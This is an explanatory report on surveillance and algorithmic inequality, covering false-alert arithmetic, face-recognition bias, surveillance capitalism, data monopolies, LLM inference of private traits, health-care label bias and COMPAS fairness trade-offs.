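Employers also monitor people, but there is little evidence that they monitor low-paid workers more. In *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025) write that workers in all sectors, remote and in person, face electronic monitoring, but their preliminary study doesn't compare monitoring by pay level. It collects press reports of cases where the same tools are used to monitor workers and people under criminal supervision. Veriato, an office productivity tracker, has also been used to monitor people on parole. People leaving prison often find only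 temporary gigs, where an app allocates and controls the work, so they may go from one closely monitored setting to another.

The same record can still matter more to someone paid by the hour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes how timekeeping software passes clock-ins, breaks and performance flags to the payroll system. If the software misses a clock-in, an hourly worker may lose wages, but a salaried manager probably won't.

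### Why exposure matters even when errors are equal

Even if a system makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone, a person it records four times as often will get four times as many false alerts on average. The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law give examples of the harm a single false alert can cause. In San Francisco, a plate reader misread a 3 as a 7, and officers pointed guns at the driver, Denise Green, and handcuffed her. Colorado police ordered Brittany Gilliam and her family, including children, out of their car at gunpoint because of an alert for a motorcycle from Montana.

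The difference in risk can be much more than fourfold when an agency acts only after several alerts. Say that it opens an investigation after three, and that false alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate. The number a person collects then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If the mean is λ, the chance of three or more is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

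P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

With a mean of 0.5 alerts, this is 1 − 0.607 × 1.625, or 1.4 per cent. With a mean of 2, it is 1 − 0.135 × 5, or 32 per cent, so four times the exposure produces about 22 times the risk.

This happens because an unlikely event has to occur three times. When alerts are very rare, the chance of three grows roughly with the cube of the mean, so fourfold exposure multiplies it by nearly 4³ = 64. The ratio is lower here because someone who averages two alerts isn't far from three. The number of alerts that the agency requires makes a large difference:

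| Alerts needed | Risk at a mean of 0.5 | Risk at a mean of 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32% | 22 |
| 5 | 0.017% | 5.3% | about 300 |

If the agency waits for five alerts instead of three before flagging someone, everyone is less likely to be flagged. For heavily watched people, the risk falls from 32 to 5 per cent. But almost all the people still flagged come from that group.

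The mathematician Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, uses the same numbers for two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each and gets about 1,400 false alerts in one and 32,300 in the other. The paper also proves a general result. If the threshold is above the mean of the less watched group, but no higher than the mean of the more watched group, the ratio between their false alerts grows at least exponentially with the threshold once the threshold is large enough. (The worked example falls just outside this condition, since its threshold is 3 and the higher mean is 2, but the direct calculation holds anyway.)

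The proof assumes that the system checks many features of each person, that each feature has a small chance of an innocent match, and that matches are independent. It also assumes that everyone is innocent and faces the same fixed threshold. Pollanen has not tested the predictions on a working surveillance system, because data from such systems are mostly secret.

Residents of the same neighbourhood differ in how many cameras they pass, and this can change the answer a good deal. Suppose that individual rates follow an exponential distribution around the same two group means. The chance of three or more alerts becomes (λ/(1 + λ))³, which is 3.7 per cent in the lightly watched group and 29.6 per cent in the other, a ratio of 8. The variation reduces the disparity in this case, because the lightly watched group now contains some people who are recorded a lot. Pollanen suggests that variation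 within groups may instead increase the disparity.

The police who stopped Green and Gilliam acted on a single alert. When one alert is enough for a stop, four times the exposure can at most quadruple the risk. The larger ratios apply to systems that add up signs of suspicion, such as matches in someone's travel and payment records.

Pollanen concludes that only equal exposure can bring equal outcomes. A higher threshold for the more watched group could equalise false alerts, but Pollanen objects that this writes the inequality into the rule. An agency could also judge alerts against the number of times it has recorded the person, since three alerts in 4,000 readings mean less than three in 1,000. That would remove much of the disparity in investigations, though people who are watched more would still have less privacy.

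### Face recognition

Face recognition errors can also affect people unequally. Police compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs, and the software returns the faces most like the suspect's, so it can wrongly pick out only people who are in the database. British forces search more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The people most exposed to a false match are therefore those whom police have arrested before.

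In December 2025, the results of tests on that system by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, became public. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone who isn't in the database that still return a match. *Urgent clarity sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology* reports that at a lower setting, which counts weaker resemblances as matches, this rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For every 10,000 such searches in each group, that means 4 false matches for white people and 550 for Black people. The rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men but 9.9 per cent for Black women.

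These gaps depend on the algorithm and the setting. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that a different system, which London's Metropolitan Police used on live video, showed statistically significant differences only at match thresholds below 0.6. The force had run ten trials at 0.55 between 2016 and 2019. In the United States, according to Privacy SOS, government testers once found that many algorithms had false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for Black and Asian people. The top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

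A better algorithm or setting helps only if the police use it. Wilding and Boffey report that British forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it told Eastern Eye has no statistically significant bias (*Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence that the old algorithm had harmed anyone in an individual case, but called this "more by luck than design".

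*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union, lists fourteen people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. Most of the known cases involve Black people. One exception is Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother from Oklahoma who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counted at least nine cases by March 2026. Calculating an error rate from either count would require knowing how many searches police ran, and some wrongful arrests have probably never come to light.

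Better algorithms wouldn't prevent all of these arrests. In at least seven cases, police put the software's match in a photo line-up with people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness picked the match. Detroit, which had three of the arrests, agreed in a 2024 settlement to stop seeking warrants based only on such line-ups. Its facial recognition searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

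Unequal exposure to surveillance is also a problem with private companies and immigration officers. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, and its false matches disproportionately affected customers in non-white neighbourhoods. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff searched an eleven-year-old girl.

In early 2026, federal agents in Minnesota used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they met and search several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, point out that agents don't know a person's immigration status before the scan, so the app also collects data on citizens. They argue that agents are more likely to scan Black migrants and that the software is more likely to misidentify them. The argument is plausible,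 but an outsider would need the number of scans by race and the app's error rates to check it.

### People missing from the data

Being recorded less can be a disadvantage. Dahir and colleagues suggest that cameras may be an amenity that Black neighbourhoods either refuse or can't get. If cameras help solve crimes, a district without them misses that benefit. Boston's Street Bump app missed potholes in districts with fewer smartphones, and lenders often turn away people with nearly empty credit files.

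Some people are missing from the data because they deliberately avoid institutions that keep records. The sociologist Sarah Brayne called this "system avoidance" in a 2014 study based on two large American surveys. People whom the police had stopped, arrested or jailed were less likely than otherwise similar people to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools. Brayne found no such difference for religious and volunteer groups, most of which don't keep such records. This suggests that people were avoiding record-keeping rather than withdrawing from public life in general.

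That comparison makes fear of records a good explanation, though it doesn't rule out others. An arrest often leaves people poorer, and a hospital visit or a bank account can cost money, while going to church is free. Fear can also keep people away for reasons unrelated to records. Gurmu and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch account of Minnesota residents who sheltered at home for weeks in 2026 because of agents' use of force.

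When people avoid services that keep records, for whatever reason, the data undercount them. Two districts might each have 1,000 diabetics. If 10 per cent avoid clinics in the first district and 30 per cent in the second, where police stop people more often, the clinics' records will show 900 patients in the first and 700 in the second. A health service that divides its budget in proportion to these records will give the second district 44 per cent of the money, although half of the diabetics live there. Those who avoid the clinics go without treatment, and those who attend rely on an underfunded service.

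To bring such patients back, a hospital would have to convince them that the police will never see its files, and what happened with the plate readers gives them reason to doubt it. Local agencies in Virginia had promised not to share their data for immigration enforcement, but VCIJ at WHRO later found about 3,000 searches of the state's network that appeared to be for that purpose.

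## What firms learn about people and people cannot learn about firms

Drivers in Norfolk learned the cameras' locations only because a court unsealed the list. People who use a search engine or a phone rarely learn even that much, because the companies that record them treat their methods as business secrets. Shoshana Zuboff thinks this imbalance in knowledge gives a few firms a new kind of power. Her critics mostly accept that the imbalance exists, but disagree about where the power comes from and how strong it is.

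### Zuboff's account

Zuboff (2019) begins with Google's early search logs. Google collected records of searches and clicks as a by-product of running its search engine, then found that it could use them to improve the results, so the value of the data went back to users. After the dot-com crash of 2001, investors pressed the company for revenue. Google began to use the same logs to match advertisements to the people most likely to click on them, and charged advertisers for the clicks. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

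Zuboff calls data beyond what a service needs to improve itself "behavioural surplus". Companies turn this surplus into predictions about users, which serve the businesses that buy them rather than the users. In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff argues that competition pushes companies to collect more data of the same kind, then more kinds of data, from cars and living rooms as well as websites. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it. The business has also spread beyond the internet. In 2018 the head of Ford spoke of data from 100 million people in its vehicles, which the company could combine with what its lending arm knew about their jobs and marriages.

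Zuboff calls the result "epistemic inequality", a widening gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. She asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. Her example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. A Google search for his name still brought up a foreclosure notice for his home long after he had resolved the matter. In 2014 the European Court of Justice upheld his right to have the link removed. Until then Google had decided who could easily learn about his past, and the ruling gave him some say in that decision. Zuboff argues that companies now make choices about disclosure that individuals used to make, so she thinks it misleading to say that privacy is disappearing.

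She exaggerates when she writes that these companies "know everything about users". Advertisers buy a probability, which may be a poor one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Data and Democracy* agrees that we know much less about data collectors than they know about us, but warns that machine-learning systems make serious errors and seem more reliable than they are.

The gap in knowledge that Zuboff describes also separates companies from rich users, so it doesn't by itself show that data collection widens the gap between rich and poor. *Social injustice in surveillance capitalism* partly connects the two through Nancy Fraser's idea that justice requires people to be able to take part in social life as equals. People who cannot find out how a company has classified them cannot challenge the classification. This does the most harm when the decision is important, so it hurts a rejected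 loan applicant more than someone who saw the wrong shoe advertisement.

### How the law protects the collector

Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, writes that surveillance capitalism "is what happened when US democracy stood down". Several legal scholars respond that the law was in place throughout and helped the companies.

In *The Biopolitical Public Domain*, Julie Cohen (2018) argues that companies treat personal information as a raw material that anyone may take. The cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser, made this practical from 1994. It allowed anyone with a web server to build up records on people, which had mostly required an existing relationship with them, such as a credit account. Once a company has gathered the information, however, it uses secrecy agreements to keep others out, which in effect makes the information its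 property.

It does this without owning the data in the usual sense. American copyright doesn't cover facts, so no company can own the fact that someone bought a pram. Kapczynski explains in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) that companies use trade secrecy and contracts to control data instead. A 1939 statement of the law limited trade secrets largely to things in continuous business use, such as a formula or a customer list. Later definitions cover almost any information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and Congress added a federal right in 2016. The standard contracts that users accept give them no access to the company's data or methods. Facebook lets advertisers reach precisely chosen groups without giving them the records used to choose those groups. Pistor observes in *Rule by Data* (2020) that a company can repeatedly sell access to the predictive power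 of its data while keeping the data.

Some terms of service also forbid research that might reveal how a platform works. Kapczynski adds that the federal anti-hacking statute made certain breaches of such terms a crime. The Supreme Court narrowed that statute in 2021, but a platform can still shut researchers out. That August, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with the help of volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. *The Platform Property Paradox* (2026) lists privacy and data protection among five layers of law that help platforms enclose their networks, alongside contract, trade secrets, anti-hacking rules and immunity for what users post.

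Firms also have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. If a search engine published its ranking formula, spammers could use it to push their pages up the results. That is a reason to withhold the formula from the public, but hardly from a regulator or an auditor bound to confidentiality.

### Data colonialism

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias go further in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), arguing that companies now appropriate human life through data much as colonial powers appropriated land and labour. They mean this literally. In both cases the taker declares a resource free to take, builds an economy on it and tells the people affected that they are sharing in progress. Cohen makes a similar comparison with European settlers, who treated America as unowned because they didn't recognise its inhabitants' claims.

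Couldry and Mejias acknowledge that data collection differs from colonialism in its violence, since colonial powers killed and enslaved people, but they say the two are alike in what the taking does for the economy. Their theory also counts a wealthy Californian with a smartwatch among the colonised, which limits its use in explaining why some groups lose more than others. Cohen described a more specific case, in which banks and telecoms companies in several African countries have tried out biometric cards that give people access to financial services and also produce marketing data. She considered the evidence mixed on whether such schemes empower or exploit people. Foreign contractors often build the systems under terms that outsiders cannot easily discover.

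### Do more data entrench large firms?

If data helped every company equally, companies would still know more about users than users know about them, but that knowledge wouldn't be concentrated in a few companies. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that a feedback loop concentrates it: users generate data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users.

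Farboodi, Mihet, Philippon and colleagues (2019) modeled the loop mathematically in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*. In their model, a company must guess the best way to serve its customers, and its quality falls with the square of its error. Each sale produces data that make the guess more accurate. A company that sells more therefore learns more, which raises its quality and gives it a reason to grow.

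A simplified version shows both the force of the loop and its limit. Let the uncertainty about what customers want start at 1, and let each record be a noisy clue with a variance of 100. After *n* records the remaining uncertainty is

V = 1 / (1 + n/100)

A company with 100 records has an uncertainty of 0.5, and a rival with 900 has 0.1. The larger company makes a clearly better product, so customers move to it. If both collect ten times as much data, their uncertainties fall to about 0.09 and 0.01, and the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08. The larger company still has nine times as much data, but its advantage is much smaller.

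The advantage can last because tastes change, so old records lose value and the company with more sales has more new ones. It can also last because a small company may run out of money before it reaches the point where more data add little. Farboodi and colleagues find that data make the largest companies larger, but that a small company that uses data well can overtake an established one if someone finances its early losses.

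Measurements mostly confirm that returns to data diminish, though at different rates in different settings. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov, Hortaçsu and colleagues found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, while data on additional products made almost no difference. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that search results became less accurate after search engines shortened the time they kept their logs.

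Klein, Kurmangaliyeva, Prüfer and colleagues (*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, 2022) found that a small search engine could match Google on popular queries but fell behind on unusual ones, for which it had few past searches to learn from. They confirmed this by holding the engine's algorithm fixed and varying the amount of data it used. A lead in data therefore matters for unusual queries, and Google's lead is large. In the US government's antitrust case, the trial judge found in 2024 that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Google's dominance also came partly from contracts. The judge found that it had paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to phone and browser companies, to be the default search engine.

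### Is surveillance the right thing to blame?

Evgeny Morozov, in his 2019 essay *Capitalism's New Clothes*, objects that Zuboff puts too much weight on surveillance and too little on ordinary capitalist competition. Companies gather data because they compete for profit, and they would use any other means that worked as well. On his view a company that charged a subscription and sold no advertising could still dominate its workers and customers. Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* makes a similar case from history. By 1991 the credit bureau Equifax had compiled details on 120 million Americans, including their purchase habits, for a marketing database on CD-ROM. (Public protest stopped its release, so the outcome wasn't inevitable.)

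In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), Cory Doctorow argues that monopoly matters more than prediction, and that Zuboff takes the advertising industry's boasts about influencing people too seriously. Facebook bought Instagram and made it hard for users to quit without leaving their friends behind. A dominant search engine that puts a false answer first will mislead people even if it knows nothing about them.

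In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, Kapczynski also finds Zuboff's account too narrow, because its focus on threats to autonomy obscures monopoly and inequality. Kapczynski suspects many companies want data more to get as much money as possible from each customer, for instance through personalized prices, than to change what people do.

These objections weaken Zuboff's explanation more than the claim about asymmetry. Monopoly and surveillance can support each other, because users who can't leave have to accept being recorded, and the records help keep rivals small. But if Doctorow is right that prediction gives companies little control over people, the most alarming part of Zuboff's account, the power to shape behaviour, needs better evidence than the companies' marketing.

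### How well targeting works

The evidence on advertising is mixed. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports experiments at eBay. When the company stopped buying advertisements on searches for its own name, 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks came back through unpaid results. Advertising on other search terms won over some new and occasional buyers, but had almost no effect on the frequent customers who accounted for most of the advertising spending.

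The profiles that data brokers sell are often poor. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers. The profiles improved the chance of finding someone with a given trait by 0 to 77 per cent compared with choosing people at random.

Large platforms do better with their own systems. Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and colleagues, some of them at Meta, ran an experiment across tens of thousands of advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Without data from outside Meta's apps, the median cost of winning an extra customer rose by about a third. Losing this data hurt small advertisers most, which complicates the idea that tracking serves only the powerful.

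What firms learn about people gives them only limited influence over what people do. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski, Nave and colleagues, 2017) reported that matching advertisements to personality raised purchases by up to 50 per cent. But in one of the experiments, about three million people saw the advertisements and only a few hundred bought something. Other researchers pointed out that Facebook's delivery system might have shown the matched and mismatched advertisements to different kinds of people, so the reported increase is also uncertain.

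A small effect is worth a lot to a company that repeats it billions of times. The best reading of these studies is that targeting makes advertising somewhat cheaper and gives the seller only slight power over any one person. A lender or employer who acts on the same data can do more harm, because neither has to persuade the person of anything.

### Language models and chatbots

Until recently a company needed many records to work out what someone had not disclosed. Language models can infer it from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as income, sex and place of residence. One user complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. The first guess of the best model, GPT-4, matched the judgement of human annotators for about 85 per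 cent of the traits, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The annotators had more information than the model, but the researchers could not check their judgements against confirmed facts about the users. Models have improved a great deal since.

Anyone with a cheap model and a stranger's posts can now make such guesses, including a stalker or a small landlord, so the ability is not limited to a few companies. The person who wrote the posts cannot tell when this has happened.

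People describe their illnesses, debts and marriages to chatbots at length, which gives chatbot companies richer data than posts do. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six American developers. All six appeared to train their models on customers' conversations by default, and some kept the conversations indefinitely. Companies may keep even the conversations that users delete. In May 2025 a court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, and the obligation lasted until September.

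Meta then announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see, except at first in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. It said it would leave out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription, matching them to the topic of the conversation. It said it would not show advertisers the conversations or sell them the data. This is the arrangement Pistor describes, in which the advertiser pays for access and the company keeps the records. People who can afford a more expensive subscription avoid the advertisements.

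Knowing a user may add little to a chatbot's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalised arguments shifted opinions by less than one percentage point more than general ones. Training a model to be persuasive had a much larger effect. However, these were single conversations with strangers, and a chatbot with access to years of someone's private conversations might be more persuasive.

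### Whether outsiders can look in

Outsiders need access to the data to check such claims. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, ended the free access that much research had relied on, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to see which posts were spreading. Meta offers approved researchers a replacement and sets the terms of its use.

Working with a company has its own risks. Meta let academics run experiments on its feeds around the 2020 US election, and one of the resulting papers found that the usual ranking algorithm exposed people to less untrustworthy news than a chronological feed did. Bagchi and colleagues later showed that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the study, which cut the share of untrustworthy news. Readers had no way to know that these changes made the published comparison a poor guide to how the feed normally worked.

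The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal right to study data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers chatbots only to the extent that they count as one of these. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to demand internal data. An older provision lets qualified researchers study data that is already public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

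The right has limits. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if the answer would expose trade secrets, so the doctrine that Kapczynski describes applies here too. The research must also concern risks within the EU, which excludes a study of how a platform treats poor users in Ohio.

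## How past inequality gets into a prediction

A predictive model learns from past cases, so if institutions treated people unequally in those cases, the model may learn to do the same. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is the classic account of how this happens. It is about hiring in the United States, but the same thing can happen wherever a model learns from records. An employer could also use a model to hide deliberate discrimination. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), Barocas and Selbst told the federal employment discrimination agency that they worried more about unintentional discrimination, which is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook.

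### A label that measures the wrong thing

An employer that wants a model to find good applicants first has to define a good employee using data it already has. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques*, imagines a company that chooses punctuality. If immigrants are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and late trains will delay them more often. The company's lateness records may be accurate, but the model will still give lower scores to immigrants who are better than their colleagues at the job itself.

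The best-documented case of this comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that selects patients for these programmes. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine them, but the researchers obtained the software's inputs and scores through a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later health and costs. They compared data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured.

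The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

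Black and white patients with similar scores from the software went on to have similar costs. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a correct forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may lack transport or time off work even when they have insurance, and many Black patients distrust the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

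A simple count would have missed the problem. Black patients made up 12 per cent of the sample and nearly 18 per cent of those above the 97th percentile, so the software might have seemed to favour them. To estimate what their share would be if illness decided, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This swap relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which no forecast can know in advance. A better guide to what a hospital could achieve is the experiment in which the researchers trained new models on the same inputs with different labels:

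| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The illness model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

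Doctors could correct the scores but did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The software's developer repeated the analysis on a larger sample of about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Using a new label that combined health with cost reduced the extra illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

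The study shows that the cost label left a wider gap than a health label would have. It does not show whom the hospital would have chosen without software, so we can't tell whether the software amplified the existing gap or only reproduced it.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Some important systems still predict spending. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) describes the formula that adjusts payments to private plans within Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The formula predicts each member's spending from their diagnoses and demographic details. Checking such a label doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for choosing the least biased label and reports a test of it on the cost problem using only 1,024 patients' records.

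The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients, but some other tools are less accurate for certain groups even on the outcome they are meant to predict. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, audited a model that UC Davis Health, a network of hospitals and clinics in California, uses to choose patients for extra care. The model predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. Among 114,311 patients, its scores for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients were too low relative to those for white patients, and its scores for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods were also relatively low. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) reports that SCORE2, a tool for predicting heart disease, performs worse in the Netherlands for poorer people and those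 of non-Dutch origin.

A 2025 law requires states to make Medicaid coverage for some adults conditional on work or similar activity by January 2027, with an exemption for people who are medically frail. States look for frail people largely in insurance claims. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, in a simulation of 17 states, the existing rules identified only 31.4 per cent of adults with a disability, from 14.3 per cent in Florida and Arizona to 45.4 per cent in New York. Among adults with a disability, the rules identified 39.1 per cent of those who were white and 26.2 per cent of those who were Black.

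The racial gap is weaker evidence than it looks because much of it comes from an assumption. Basu and Berkowitz assumed, from earlier research, that claims reveal a qualifying condition in 72 per cent of white patients but only 58 per cent of Black patients. The differences between states are stronger evidence because they come partly from written rules, such as how many daily activities a person must struggle with to qualify. Better rules helped everyone in the simulation, but narrowed the gap between Black and white adults only from 12.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

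### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Diagnoses are a better label than cost, but a patient has a diagnosis on file only if a doctor looked for the disease and recorded it. Employers' records can have similar gaps. A company that has always rejected applicants without a degree has no record of how any of them would have done the job. Even if 300 out of 1,000 such applicants would have done it well, a model trained on the company's files cannot learn this. Testing the model on the company's own staff won't reveal the mistake, because they all have degrees.

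To measure what the records miss, researchers need the outcome for everyone. UK Biobank, a large British health study, comes close because it tested its volunteers' blood whether or not a doctor had a reason to. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared these tests with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19 per cent had no record of the disease. The figure was 32 per cent for chronic kidney disease and 62 per cent for anaemia. The researchers then trained models to identify undiagnosed people who should be tested. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with abnormal values than models trained on the blood tests. Not every missing record is a mistake, because a single abnormal value isn't a diagnosis and a doctor may reasonably decide not to record a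 borderline one.

The gaps in the records did not consistently disadvantage poorer or non-white people. Among participants with unrecorded anaemia, doctors were 11 percentage points more likely to record the condition within five years in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived, and 14 points more likely in non-white than in white people. Differences in severity did not explain this. But doctors recognised diabetes more slowly in non-white people, after adjustment for other characteristics. Selective records can therefore disadvantage either group, and which group may differ between diseases in the same files.

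### Unequal treatment recorded as behaviour

Sometimes the record is wrong about what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a warehouse has two teams of 100 people, and 20 people in each team break a safety rule. A supervisor watches one team closely and writes up all 20, but notices only 10 in the other. A model trained on these reports will predict that members of the first team are twice as likely to break the rule. Unlike the lateness in the punctuality example, which was real, this difference between the teams exists only in the supervisor's reports.

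Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who rates disabled workers lower than colleagues who perform equally well. A computer cannot detect this bias, so it processes the ratings as if they were accurate. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) applies the same reasoning to arrest records, which can also become data for the next forecast if officers go to the places the last forecast identified.

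This is hard to repair afterwards. To correct the warehouse reports, someone would need to know how many people in the second team broke the rule without being seen, and nobody wrote that down. Barocas and Selbst conclude that there is often no obvious way to rid old data of past discrimination.

### Proxies, and models that are too accurate

A model with complete records and a sound label can still disadvantage a group. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that one of the best predictors was how far they lived from work. Because American housing is racially segregated, distance can be a proxy for race. Evolv therefore decided not to use it, but Barocas and Selbst report that other companies do.

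Suppose that, among employees of every race, 30 per cent of those who live far from work quit within a year, compared with 10 per cent of those who live nearby. An employer uses a model to predict quitting from distance and rejects everyone who lives far away. If 60 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white applicants live far away, the employer rejects three times as large a share of Black applicants as of white applicants, even though the model doesn't use race and its forecasts are correct.

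Barocas and Selbst call such models "too good" because they accurately pick up a difference that segregation created. Under American employment law, these models are harder to challenge than ones that predict badly. An employer may defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and a model that predicts job performance well has a good chance of meeting that standard.

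When employers rely on coarse information, such as a university's reputation, they overlook capable people who studied elsewhere. Members of disadvantaged groups are more likely to be overlooked in this way. More detailed data can help in such cases, and Barocas and Selbst report that some hiring tools have used it to make workforces more diverse.

### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

The best-known dispute over accuracy and fairness concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica journalists compared the scores with what defendants later did. As *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) recounts, the score disproportionately misclassified Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending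 for both groups, which can be true even when the errors differ by race.

The company was appealing to calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. ProPublica looked at error rates: the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags (the false positive rate) and the share of people with it whom the model misses (the false negative rate). Suppose a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the base rate, meaning the share who are arrested again, is 50 per cent in Group A and 30 per cent in Group B:

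| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, arrested again | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Scored low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, arrested again | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since in both groups high risk means a 60 per cent chance of being arrested again and low risk means 20 per cent. Yet among people who would not be arrested again, those in Group A are about four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as high risk as those in Group B.

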